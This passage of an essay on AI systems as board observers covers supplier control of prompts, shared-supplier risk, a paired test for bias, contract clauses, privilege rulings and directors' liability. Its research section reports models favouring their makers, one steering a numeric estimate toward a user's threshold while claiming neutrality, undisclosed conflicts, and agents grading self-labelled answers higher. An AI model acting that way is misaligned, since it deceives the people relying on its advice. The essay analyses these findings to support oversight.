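Because Maia is proprietary, Mubadala presumably controls its system prompt, tools and updates. It may also influence the other layers. The World Economic Forum's *How AI can redefine investment strategy and generate value for financial firms* (2025), an article written from Mubadala's point of view, describes funds that persuade portfolio companies to adopt AI and then supply the teams, tools and training. If directors receive this training, it also teaches them what to ask the system.

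For the documents layer, Mubadala plans to introduce a database of more than 500,000 deal documents in 2027, according to *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala develops AI 'Super Brain' to boost decision making* (Cabral, 2026). The fund's staff could then search past deals. But if Mubadala also connected the database to Maia in a portfolio company's boardroom, the directors would get advice based on documents they could not read.

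Maia's role on the investment committee also raises the question of who gets to use such a system before a decision. Al Mubarak told a conference in Pittsburgh that both committee members and the teams pitching investments interact directly with the AI copilot, The Circuit reported in *Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund's 'AI copilot' at conference in Pittsburgh*. This lets the people who know a proposal best answer the copilot's questions. If those teams can also test drafts on it in advance, they can keep rewording the proposal until the copilot responds favorably.

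### Models that favour their makers

Companies that build their own applications usually still buy the underlying model, and their directors cannot see how the developer trained it. That training might slant the model in the developer's favour, and Finke and Casper tested for this. They had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The researchers found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google, though this does not prove that those models are neutral.

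The effect for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned everyone else. Finke and Casper point out that nobody would use a model that scored anywhere near 1, so 0.15 is larger than it sounds. They do not know whether the developers intended the effect.

Each answer looks harmless on its own. When the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, the model advised keeping the subscription. A sensible friend might have given the same advice, so the researchers could detect the slant only by comparing many answers.

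In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested advice closer to a board's work by asking models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioning that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

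In one task, Betley and colleagues asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the estimate had to be 40 million or less for the donation to happen. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, cut its assumption from 450 spots per giraffe to 300, and finished at 36 million. Along the way, it stated that its answer did not depend on how the user had framed the question. A valuation could reach $200 million in the same way, through small adjustments that each seem defensible.

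In another experiment, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT's. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured answers labelled as GPT's on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex, so a board should not rely on a line in the system prompt to keep its AI adviser neutral.

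Many of these biases were small, and Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks on Claude first, so the results are not a ranking of the makers. The biases matter most to a board choosing an AI supplier or investing in an AI company. Neither group of researchers tested whether a model favours a shareholder that writes its instructions, though that bias would be much easier to create on purpose. A bias can also arise without anyone configuring it. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

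### One supplier for many boards

A slant or mistake in a popular product can affect many companies at once. Finke and Casper observe that every copy of an AI model has the same biases, whereas people's biases vary. Diligent serves more than 25,000 organisations and 700,000 board members, according to BriefGlance's *Diligent Automates Board Functions with AI Agents, Expanding GRC Scope*. Most may never use its AI Board Member, but Diligent can offer it to all of them.

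Suppose 100 boards are deciding whether to take out a long-term loan, and each follows an AI adviser that has a 10% chance of misjudging interest rates. If the boards use 100 unrelated systems, about ten of them will make the mistake, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in 1,000. If they all use the same system, there is a 90% chance that none makes the mistake and a 10% chance that all 100 do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but with a shared system the companies get into trouble together, when their lenders are least able to absorb the losses and their rivals are unable to buy their assets.

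A single board has little reason to prevent this, because its own risk is 10% either way and the popular product may be cheaper. Regulators are better placed to address it, especially for banks.

Similar advice can cause trouble even when it is sound. Five rivals whose systems all recommend buying the same kind of business will bid against each other and overpay. A seller that subscribes to the buyer's system can privately test and revise its sale document until the system recommends the purchase at a high price.

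Several of these ties already exist in Abu Dhabi. Mubadala developed an AI governance monitor with Inception and sold it to three other companies, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala says needs more compute to power AI push* (2025). Inception belongs to the G42 group, in which Mubadala is an investor. G42 also worked with IHC on a tool that analyses board discussions in real time, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi boardrooms more open to AI oversight than Fortune 100* (2025). Mubadala sold its monitor as a white-label product, which buyers can put their own names on, so two boards could use the same software without realising it.

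Switching suppliers does not always help, because two products may run on the same model. A board should ask each supplier which model it uses. Concentration also has an advantage, since a large supplier can afford more testing and hears about errors from more customers. A hundred systems built in-house might make more mistakes in total, but they would be less likely to make them at the same time.

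### A paired test on the $200 million purchase

Directors can check whether the AI favours a shareholder by using the method of Betley and colleagues, which changes one detail of a question and compares the answers. In the invented example, an independent person would prepare two versions of the board paper, one naming the 40% shareholder as the seller and the other naming a company with no connection to the buyer. Everything else, including the price and forecasts, would stay the same.

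The tester runs each version 100 times, starting a new session each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Someone who does not know which version produced each answer then marks whether it recommends approval. If the AI observer recommends approval 71 times when the seller is the shareholder and 48 times when the seller is a stranger, the gap is 23 percentage points.

Some gap would appear by chance even if the seller's name made no difference. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one set of runs to the next:

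√(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.0675

The gap is about 3.4 standard errors (0.23 / 0.0675). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than once in 1,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap is about 10 to 36 points.

The tester would need to run each version many times. With only ten runs of each, a result of seven approvals against five would show very little, because the 20-point gap is less than one standard error. Even 100 runs of each can miss a small slant, and the tester would need roughly 1,500 of each to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of five points. The computing should cost little compared with a $200 million purchase, and most of the work lies in preparing a convincing second set of papers.

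A gap of 23 points does not prove that anyone rigged the system. The shareholder would bear 40% of any loss to the buyer, which could be an honest reason to prefer it as seller. But it would still gain a net $30 million, and directors normally treat a purchase from a large shareholder with extra caution. The board should ask the shareholder to explain the gap and disregard the system's advice on the deal in the meantime. A third version that does not identify the seller would help show whether the system raises its score for the shareholder or lowers it for other sellers.

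The test would miss any slant that affects both versions equally. If both papers include the seller's optimistic forecasts, or the calculator uses too high a growth rate in both, the approval rates could match even though the advice is wrong. In this example the business is worth only $150 million, so even the 48 approvals for the stranger's offer suggest a problem. The tester can find this kind of error by keeping the seller's name the same and replacing its forecasts with independent ones.

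The system might also recognise the real seller from the product descriptions or from other files it can search, which would shrink the gap in approval rates. Approval rates don't measure differences in price or emphasis. An AI observer could approve both versions equally often but advise bargaining harder with the stranger, so the tester should also compare the suggested prices and the listed risks.

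The 200 runs all concern a single deal, so they show how the system treats this paper but not how it would treat a loan from the shareholder or a dispute with the shareholder. They also apply only to the configuration the tester used, and a shareholder that knows the test date could change the instructions the next day.

### Controls and what they cost

The most useful control is to put independent directors in charge of the configuration. This also answers much of the objection that technology bought by managers will serve managers. In the $200 million purchase, these directors need to be independent of the shareholder too. A committee of two or three could choose the supplier, approve the system prompt, decide which files the system can search and hold the administrator's account. Few directors can do the technical work, so the committee has to pay for a specialist who reports to it and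 not to the chief executive. If nobody on the committee understands the specialist's work, the specialist will in practice decide how the system is configured.

Two-person approval makes it harder for the specialist, or anyone else, to act alone. One person proposes each change and an independent director approves it, and the software must block any change that does not have both people's agreement. xAI's experience shows why the software has to enforce the rule. Requiring approval delays changes, which could be serious if the system is giving plainly wrong advice or exposing confidential papers. The board can therefore allow either person to switch the system off, or restore the last approved version, without waiting for the other. Two-person approval does not stop a change that both people want, and a busy director may approve changes without reading them.

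A dated change log lets the other directors see what those two people have done. It should record the old and new wording of each instruction, the reason for the change, the files added or removed, and the version of the model. If the AI observer's advice became more favorable to the purchase in March, directors can look up what else changed that month. Logging every run as well would expose a manager who ran the system five times and showed the board only one answer. xAI published its prompts. A company whose prompts mention confidential plans cannot do that, but it can show the log to all its directors.

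Keeping the log is inexpensive, though an opponent in a lawsuit may ask to see it. Diligent's chief executive told the Financial Times that directors can choose to have the chatbot's memory wiped after each meeting. This reduces what a court could obtain, but it also makes the advice harder to check. A company's log won't record changes that the supplier makes on its own side, so the contract should require notice of them and let the company keep its current version until it has tested the new one. While it delays the update, the company goes without improvements and possibly security fixes, and suppliers eventually retire old versions.

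An outside auditor can check who really has editing rights, compare the live prompt with the approved one, look for missing files and run paired tests that the configurer has not seen. The audit requires the company to pay a fee and show its board papers to another outsider. The independent directors should hire the auditor, since an auditor who depends on the chief executive or the shareholder for the next contract has a reason to find nothing wrong. A yearly audit could easily miss an instruction added for one deal and removed the next day, so some of the tests should be unannounced. If the supplier refuses to show the auditor its part of the system prompt, the board should exclude the system from any decision in which the supplier or its owners have an interest.

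The last control is a second opinion from another developer's model. If each model misses a serious flaw in a deal 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. Models learn from much of the same text, so the true figure is probably higher. It could approach 20% if both rely on the seller's forecasts, which is why the second model needs independent data. Adding a second model also means that the company has to pay for and secure two systems, and that its directors have more to read.

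The expense of a second model and an audit is hard to justify for routine matters such as summarising board papers, where independent ownership and a change log will usually be enough. In the $200 million purchase, the other shareholders stand to lose $30 million, so the board should pay for both before it votes.

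## Writing the terms of the seat: information, confidentiality and removal

The document that creates the seat needs to provide for audits and change logs, because a supplier or shareholder has to accept them only if it has agreed to. Human observers also depend on such a document for almost everything. Gasaway and Winter explain that company law gives them neither a director's access to information nor a director's duty to keep it confidential. The terms for an AI observer can start from a human observer's agreement and add whatever that agreement leaves out because it assumes the observer is a person.

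NVCA's *Model IRA* (2025), a template investors' rights agreement from the trade body for American venture capital funds, is a widely available starting point. Its observer clause requires the company to invite the investor's representative to every board meeting and send that person whatever it sends the directors, as long as the investor keeps a stated number of shares. The representative must keep the information confidential. The company may withhold papers or exclude the representative from part of a meeting to protect legal advice, trade secrets or its competitive position, or because the investor has a conflict of interest.

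### Papers and meetings

An AI observer may be given access to the board's whole document library, including papers from years before the seat existed, whereas a human observer receives papers one meeting at a time and forgets much of what they contain. The terms should therefore list the folders the AI observer can open.

The terms also need to deal with minutes, which the template gives to observers automatically. If the AI observer is excluded from the discussion of the $200 million purchase, it would normally still receive the minutes of that discussion in the next board pack. An exclusion therefore has to cover every later document on the same subject, including transcripts and summaries that other AI tools produce.

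Everyone can see when a person leaves the room, but software might still be running unnoticed on a laptop or a video call. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes a complaint alleging that Granola's notetaking bot joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. The system should join meetings only through one account that the company controls, and the company secretary should disconnect it for closed sessions instead of muting it. The terms should also say whether the seat covers committees. Human observers' agreements typically cover them, but a pay committee discusses named individuals and may not want a transcript.

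### Confidentiality, storage and training

Agreements for human observers can be looser about confidentiality than a board might expect. The NVCA template lets an investor use the company's information to monitor its investment, and share that information with affiliates and partners in the ordinary course of business if it tells them to keep it confidential. An agreement in Law Insider's *Board Observation Rights Agreement* requires the observer to pass board information to any member of the investor's group that asks for it and has signed the confidentiality agreement. NVCA's clause required observers to treat information in a "fiduciary manner" until the association removed those words in 2020, according to Gasaway and Winter.

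A 40% shareholder that supplied an AI observer on such terms could argue that its deal team was an affiliate and was therefore allowed to see the system's output. It could also argue that training its own model on the board's papers helped it to monitor its investment. A court might reject both arguments, but it is cheaper to rule them out in the contract. The terms should limit the use of the company's information to advising its board, and should name every business that has access to it. For a product like BoardNavigator, these would be the model's developer, the cloud host and the software supplier.

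The ban on training matters most because training is hard to undo. A supplier can delete a file, but nobody can easily remove the file's influence from a model trained on it, and the model might reproduce parts of the file for another customer. Ruehr also describes litigation claiming that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations. The ban should cover recordings, questions and answers as well as papers, and should say that "improving the service" counts as training.

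The storage clause should specify the country where the data is stored, because location affects which courts and authorities can demand it. It should also specify who can read the data there. SKAI's host, for example, is a company that the fund's board oversees. A company that runs the system on its own premises, as IHC does, remains responsible for security.

A system that remembers earlier meetings can point out that this year's sales forecast repeats last year's mistake, but it could also bring confidential information into a discussion where it doesn't belong. The company should be able to read and erase whatever the system stores between meetings, and the supplier should have to disclose any logs it keeps.

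### What Heppner decided about legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice from an opponent in court. The client can lose it by sharing the advice with an outsider. Directors of a Delaware company share the company's privilege, but observers do not, so showing them legal advice would destroy the privilege in most circumstances, according to Gasaway and Winter. Observer agreements therefore commonly exclude observers while lawyers advise the board.

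It is less clear whether an AI system counts as an outsider. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, considered the case of Bradley Heppner, a finance executive charged with fraud. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to work out his possible defence. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Heppner said he had prepared them so he could talk to his lawyers, but the lawyers conceded they had not told him to use Claude.

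Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged. He thought it was enough that Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Because Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, the question was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving it. Whether he later showed the results to his lawyers did not matter. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional working as a lawyer's agent. He added that Heppner had waived any privilege in advice from his lawyers that he typed into Claude.

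Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, an American rule that protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument too, because the lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reveal their strategy.

### Later rulings and a company's own system

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, count four civil rulings up to June 2026 in which other courts were more protective of work product. In Warner v. Gilbarco and Morgan v. V2X, federal courts in Michigan and Colorado protected the AI-assisted work of people representing themselves. They reasoned that a party loses work-product protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and that typing into an AI tool does neither.

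In Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital, the Texas Business Court applied the same reasoning to a party with lawyers in an ordinary commercial dispute, but still ordered that party to hand over pages that were not work product. In Assini v. Hayward, a New York state court then blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account and compared using AI to storing files in the cloud.

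None of these cases involved an AI system advising a board, and most of what such a system produces would fall outside both protections. Its analysis of a proposed factory, for example, is neither a lawyer's advice nor preparation for a lawsuit, even if the company runs the system in-house. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) warns that even a confidential company platform does not automatically make discussions of legal strategy privileged. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) predicts more protection when a company uses a business version of an AI tool at its lawyers' direction, a situation close to the one Rakoff left open.

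Attorney-client privilege is harder to protect when an AI observer listens while lawyers advise the board. If no outsider can read what the system holds, the company can argue that the system resembles cloud storage. If a shareholder can read the transcript, the company should expect the same result as if the shareholder's employee had been in the room. Work product protection is harder to lose because it can survive disclosure to an outsider who is not an adversary, but in the $200 million purchase the shareholder that supplies the system is the adversary.

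Until a court rules on a board's own system, the board should disconnect it during legal advice and let its lawyers choose a separate tool for legal work. A lawyer's presence does not by itself make an AI recording privileged, according to JD Supra's *Pause Before You Prompt*. Australian boards have even less guidance, because courts there have yet to test privilege over AI-assisted work (Adhikari, 2026, *The AI question your firm's risk committee hasn't thought to ask*).

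If a company is in a lawsuit, its board papers may contain the other side's confidential documents. The court in Morgan barred the parties from putting such material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on the material or disclosing it. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar order in another case. A contractual ban on training therefore also helps a company obey court orders.

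### Prompts and transcripts as evidence

In American litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Courts treat AI prompts and answers like any other electronic record, according to *Defining the Discoverability and Privilege of AI-Generated Materials* (Boxer, Delgado and Borneman, 2026). The paper gives the example of an employee who uses AI to compile a timeline of a difficult negotiation and never checks it. When the contract ends up in court two years later, the company has to hand over the inaccurate timeline.

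A chatbot's advice became evidence against a company in Fortis Advisors v. Krafton, a March 2026 Delaware court decision. The video game company Krafton had bought the studio that makes Subnautica and promised a further payment if sales were high enough. By May 2025, Krafton's main forecast put that payment at $191.8 million. A colleague warned Krafton's chief executive that firing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment, so he turned to ChatGPT. The resulting plan included locking the studio out of the platform it needed to publish its next game. The judge found that Krafton followed most of the plan and held that the company had no valid cause to fire the leaders.

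Krafton's chief executive admitted deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, but he had already pasted some of the answers into messages to colleagues. Levine and Medina (2026) explain in *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* that Krafton had to produce those messages. The court therefore read the chatbot's plan without seeing all the questions that led to it. Levine and Medina add that the dispute over the missing logs ended without a published ruling.

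Deletion had worse consequences in a case about the sale of World Wrestling Entertainment. The company's lawyers had told Vince McMahon, its controlling shareholder, and others to preserve messages, but McMahon and the others set the messaging app Signal to delete theirs within hours or days. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery decided it would presume certain facts true unless the defendants could disprove them with clear and convincing evidence. The duty to preserve evidence starts when a party should reasonably expect litigation, and in a merger that can be before the lawyers send any notice to preserve it.

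Diligent offers an option to wipe an AI system's memory after each meeting. This may be harmless when nobody has reason to expect a lawsuit, but it would be reckless in the $200 million purchase, because a board buying from a 40% shareholder should expect the other shareholders to sue. Wiping it could also destroy the directors' best evidence that they challenged the valuation.

Keeping everything also has drawbacks, because a full transcript preserves every careless remark. A reasonable compromise is to keep the questions and answers on board matters, including the answers nobody used, and to delete audio and working notes on a fixed schedule. The company's lawyer must be able to stop the deletion at once, including of copies the supplier holds. The Assini subpoena shows that an opponent may go straight to the supplier, so the supplier should have to warn the company before handing anything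 over.

### One observer on rival boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law, generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. A shared director could pass one company's pricing plans to the other or discourage both from competing hard. Gasaway and Winter explain that the ban can also cover two people who represent the same investor on the two boards.

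Investors have used observer seats to avoid the ban. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice argued that observers should face the same prohibitions as directors. Two Republican commissioners, including the incoming chairman, agreed, so the position may outlast the administration that adopted it, though it does not bind the courts. The agencies' merger guidelines also treat a minority investor's right to appoint an observer as a possible threat to competition, partly because of the information the observer receives.

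Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after American and British regulators had raised concerns about its influence over the board, according to *Microsoft gives up OpenAI observer seat amid regulator scrutiny* (Robson, 2024). Microsoft's letter cited the board's progress and made no admission about competition law, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's*, points out that if Apple had joined Microsoft as an observer, two of OpenAI's major partners would have sat in on the same board. Because the two compete, each might have learned about the other's plans from OpenAI's papers.

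An AI observer on two rival boards raises the same concern if information can pass between them. Section 8 refers to a person, and although software is not one, the investor or supplier behind it can be. Suppose an investor places its system on the boards of two cement makers, and the first plans to raise prices in March. If the second asks the system how its rivals are likely to behave, the system could draw on that plan without anyone intending it to. Mubadala would need to prevent this if it placed Maia on the boards of two competing companies.

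The concern is much weaker if two rivals use the same underlying model but have separate files and memories and no common investor behind the seats. Their boards may still get similar advice, but neither learns the other's secrets. A company can test the separation by putting an invented fact in its own files, such as the code name of a nonexistent project. If the supplier's auditor can get the system to reveal that name from another customer's account, the separation has failed.

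In the United States, a foreign investor's right to appoint an observer, or its access to important unpublished technical information, can bring an investment in a sensitive business under national security review. The investor could argue that an AI system is not an observer, but that argument would not help if the system gave the investor the technical information.

### Ending or suspending the seat

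A human observer's seat usually ends when the reason for it does. For example, NVCA's template ends the right when the company goes public, and a lenders' clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Board Observers Clause in Contracts* ends it when the borrower has repaid the debt. A company that chooses its own AI observer has no such event, so it should set an expiry date and make renewal depend on a fresh trial. The company should also be able to end the seat early if the supplier changes owners, since the new owner might be a rival.

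The board has to be able to stop a faulty system quickly without letting a chief executive switch off a working one because its questions are awkward. It can do this by setting different rules for suspension and removal. One independent director could suspend the system immediately, but the suspension would lapse at the next board meeting unless the board extended it. Only the full board could remove the system, and directors connected with the supplier would not vote.

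A right to switch the system off is of little use if the supplier holds the only administrator's account. If a shareholder runs the system on its own servers, the company can stop sending it new papers but cannot erase those it already has. The company should therefore control the connection and the stored data, and should test the off switch before the first meeting.

### Model wording

In these clauses, "Provider" means the supplier and any shareholder that supplies or controls the system. The company's lawyers would need to adapt the clauses to local law.

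1. **Use of information.** The Provider shall use the Company's information only to advise the Company's board. It shall not use that information to train or improve any model, or make it available to any other customer, investor or affiliate. It shall store the information only in the countries and with the businesses listed in the schedule.

2. **Exclusion.** The chair shall exclude the System from any matter in which the Provider has an interest, and from all legal advice unless the Company's lawyer agrees otherwise in writing. If the chair has a conflict, an independent director shall decide. The Company shall disconnect the System and withhold every paper, minute and transcript on the excluded matter, including later ones.

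3. **Records.** The Company shall keep every question put to the System on a board matter, every answer, and the version that produced it, for the same period as its minutes. The Provider shall delete recordings and working notes after 90 days unless the Company's lawyer tells it to preserve them. The Provider shall notify the Company before disclosing any record to a third party, unless the law forbids it.

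4. **Suspension and removal.** Any independent director may suspend the System immediately. The suspension ends at the next board meeting unless the board extends it. Only the board may remove the System, and no director connected with the Provider may vote on its suspension, removal or renewal. The seat ends after 12 months unless the board renews it. When the seat ends, the Provider shall return the Company's records, delete its own copies except those it must preserve by law or on the instructions of the Company's lawyer, and confirm in writing that it has done so.

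## Working out who is liable when the advice is wrong

Good terms let a company exclude an AI observer from a conflicted deal, but only if somebody invokes them. Suppose the board in the invented example let the system stay, accepted its valuation and paid the 40% shareholder $200 million for the business. Two years later, the company writes the business down by $120 million, to $80 million. The other shareholders cannot sue the software, so they have to find a person or company that broke a duty or a promise and can afford to pay.

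### Directors who relied on the system

Directors cannot check every figure themselves, so company law protects them when they reasonably rely on others. Under subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024), directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. They can also rely on any "other person" whom the company chose with reasonable care, about matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

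An AI observer does not plainly fit anywhere on that list. According to Mondaq, AI is not a "person" under the statute, so directors have to rely on the people who use and check it. On that reading, the statute could protect directors who relied on a valuation that the finance chief had tested and adopted, but not on one that came straight from the system. A court would probably resist the argument that filing the output makes it one of the company's "records", because that would protect reliance on any unchecked document in the files.

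Even relying on a human expert protects directors only conditionally. In Brehm v Eisner (2000), a case about a Disney executive's severance pay, Delaware's Supreme Court said shareholders can overcome this defence by showing, for example, that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, that nobody chose the expert carefully, or that a problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent. A board would struggle to show that it had chosen an AI system carefully if the seller had installed it.

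California's list of those whose advice directors may rely on, in section 309(b) of its Corporations Code, covers officers, employees, committees, lawyers, accountants and "other persons" with relevant expertise. Unlike Delaware's, it does not mention careful selection of advisers, a difference that National Law Review discusses. JD Supra suggests that AI might qualify as a person in California because the code defines the word so vaguely, but that is a weak argument for a board to rely on when making a $200 million purchase.

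A director who loses the reliance defence is liable only if shareholders also prove a breach. In Delaware, proving a breach of the duty of care means proving gross negligence. Shareholders did so in Smith v Van Gorkom (1985). The board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had approved its sale at $55 a share in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The directors had seen no valuation study and had not asked how he arrived at the price. The court found them grossly negligent even though $55 was well above the market price. It also refused to treat the talk as a report they could rely on, because Van Gorkom knew too little about the deal. The case settled for $23.5 million.

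Directors who accept an AI observer's figure of $200 million without asking where its growth rate came from make much the same mistake, but they would probably not have to pay damages. In 1986 Delaware began letting companies exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have done so. The exemption does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who seek damages from directors usually have to allege one of those.

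Australian law is stricter. In ASIC v Healey (2011), the directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that classed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and auditors had also missed the error. The judge held that directors had to read and understand the accounts themselves, taking "a diligent and intelligent interest in the information available". The court publicly found that the outside directors had broken the law but did not fine them.

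Andrew Bell, chief justice of New South Wales, applies these principles to AI in *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Australia's reliance defence also lists the people directors may rely on, and it requires directors to assess the advice independently. Bell asks how they could do that when they cannot see the data or reasoning behind it. If an employee or outside expert used AI to prepare the advice, the directors may need grounds to believe that this person knows how to use it responsibly. Bell also finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation could invoke the business judgment rule, because the rule requires the director to rationally believe that the decision is good for the company.

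### Warnings that directors ignored

A board can also err by rejecting good advice. Delaware's main authorities on this are the oversight cases beginning with Caremark (1996). Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. In Marchand v Barnhill (2019), contaminated ice cream had killed three people, and the maker's board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' lawsuit to proceed.

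The law firm Goodwin (2026) writes that AI can serve the duties of care and oversight "but discharge neither". If an AI system selects the risks that directors hear about, the directors have to oversee it as they would any other reporting system. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning the system never gave, so a missed risk does not by itself make them liable. But they can be liable if they consciously ignore signs that the system is failing, such as a sudden drop in the number of alerts or a regulator's inquiry into something the system had treated as safe.

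A recent Australian case shows how much directors' liability can depend on what they were told. In ASIC v Bekier, decided in March 2026, the corporate regulator sued the former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment over its handling of money-laundering risks. Longo (2026) reports in *It's tough being a director* that the court found breaches by the chief executive and the general counsel but dismissed the case against the outside directors. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, some of the relevant information was in the directors' board packs, but it was sometimes buried in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. The outside directors had no reason to stop trusting management.

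An AI adviser that reads every appendix could have given them that reason. This would help a board that acts on what it learns, but it would also take away the defence that worked for Star's directors. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand certain board records before they sue, and *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) describes the board record as the main evidence for both the plaintiffs and the company.

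AI also makes it easy to produce warnings that look prescient later. Suppose a system lists ten risks for each of 40 proposals a year. If only 3% of those 400 risks materialise, shareholders will have 12 correct warnings to quote, and they are unlikely to mention the other 388. Delaware courts have resisted this kind of hindsight about business risks. In a 2009 case, Citigroup's shareholders pointed to many public signs that the American mortgage market was collapsing. The judge dismissed their oversight claim because how much business risk to take is a judgment courts generally leave to directors.

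Directors take a greater risk by ignoring a warning that the company is breaking the law than by rejecting business advice, because they have no discretion to let lawbreaking continue. If an AI adviser flags possible falsification of safety tests at a factory, the board should assign someone to investigate and report back. Directors can reject the adviser's assessment that a price is too high, provided they have considered it.

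In the invented example, suppose the board's own AI adviser had valued the business at $150 million and the directors paid $200 million anyway. If the minutes record that they hired an independent valuer and had reasons to prefer the higher figure, the AI's valuation helps to prove that they considered the opposing view. Without that record, the valuation may be the most damaging document in the case. Krafton's chief executive wrongly followed ChatGPT's advice and wrongly disregarded a colleague's warning, although the studio's sellers sued for breach of contract, not breach of a director's duty.

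### Whether courts should still defer

In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that AI weakens the reason for the business judgment rule. They write that courts defer to directors' decisions on the assumption that those decisions are mainly the directors' own. That assumption fails if a board follows a system whose reasoning it does not understand and has not questioned.

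Montagnani and Passador use the European Union's AI Act as a benchmark. The Act requires human oversight, record-keeping and risk assessment for high-risk systems, though it does not regulate boards. They expect courts to become used to such standards and to question why a board that ignored them deserves deference. They compare uncritical use of AI with reliance on conflicted bankers. In the 2011 Del Monte case, a Delaware judge faulted directors for failing to supervise an investment bank that also wanted to lend to the buyer. Montagnani and Passador would also extend the duty of loyalty to require directors to disclose any influence over, or benefit from, the AI systems their board uses.

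The argument is weakest where it extends the Act to the boardroom, because general advice to boards is not on the Act's high-risk list. The Act's required assessment of effects on fundamental rights, for example, applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. A judge deciding whether a company overpaid for a business has little reason to borrow the Act's standards. Montagnani and Passador also warn that the Act's paperwork could reduce oversight to a formality, so it is an odd test of whether directors exercised judgment.

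Matera replies that existing law is adequate. AI changes how directors prove good faith, through records of testing, reviews and follow-up, but not the standard they have to meet. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, notes that the law already encourages directors to delegate many decisions and sometimes obliges them to take expert advice. Few directors can check a geologist's estimate of an oil field, but courts don't treat relying on it as abdication. Unlike an AI system, however, a geologist can answer questions under oath and has a reputation to lose.

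In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Montagnani and Passador don't propose new duties or want courts to abandon the rule, and Matera agrees that blind reliance is unprotected. They would disagree about a board that acted honestly but couldn't explain how its AI adviser worked. Matera's position seems to describe current law better, since he does not think directors need to understand a model's inner workings. But a court that adopted Bell's reasoning in Australia could reach Montagnani and Passador's result without mentioning the AI Act.

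Directors might also be liable for not using AI, as under Zhao's proposed duty to consult it. The law professor Michael Siebecker suggests a milder version in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*. Boards could decline to use the available tools if they had a sound reason, less would be expected of small companies, and directors who made a documented, good-faith effort would get substantial protection. Bell, however, thinks a duty to consult every possible source may be too prescriptive, because boards often have to decide quickly and need only enough reliable information.

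### The shareholder behind the system

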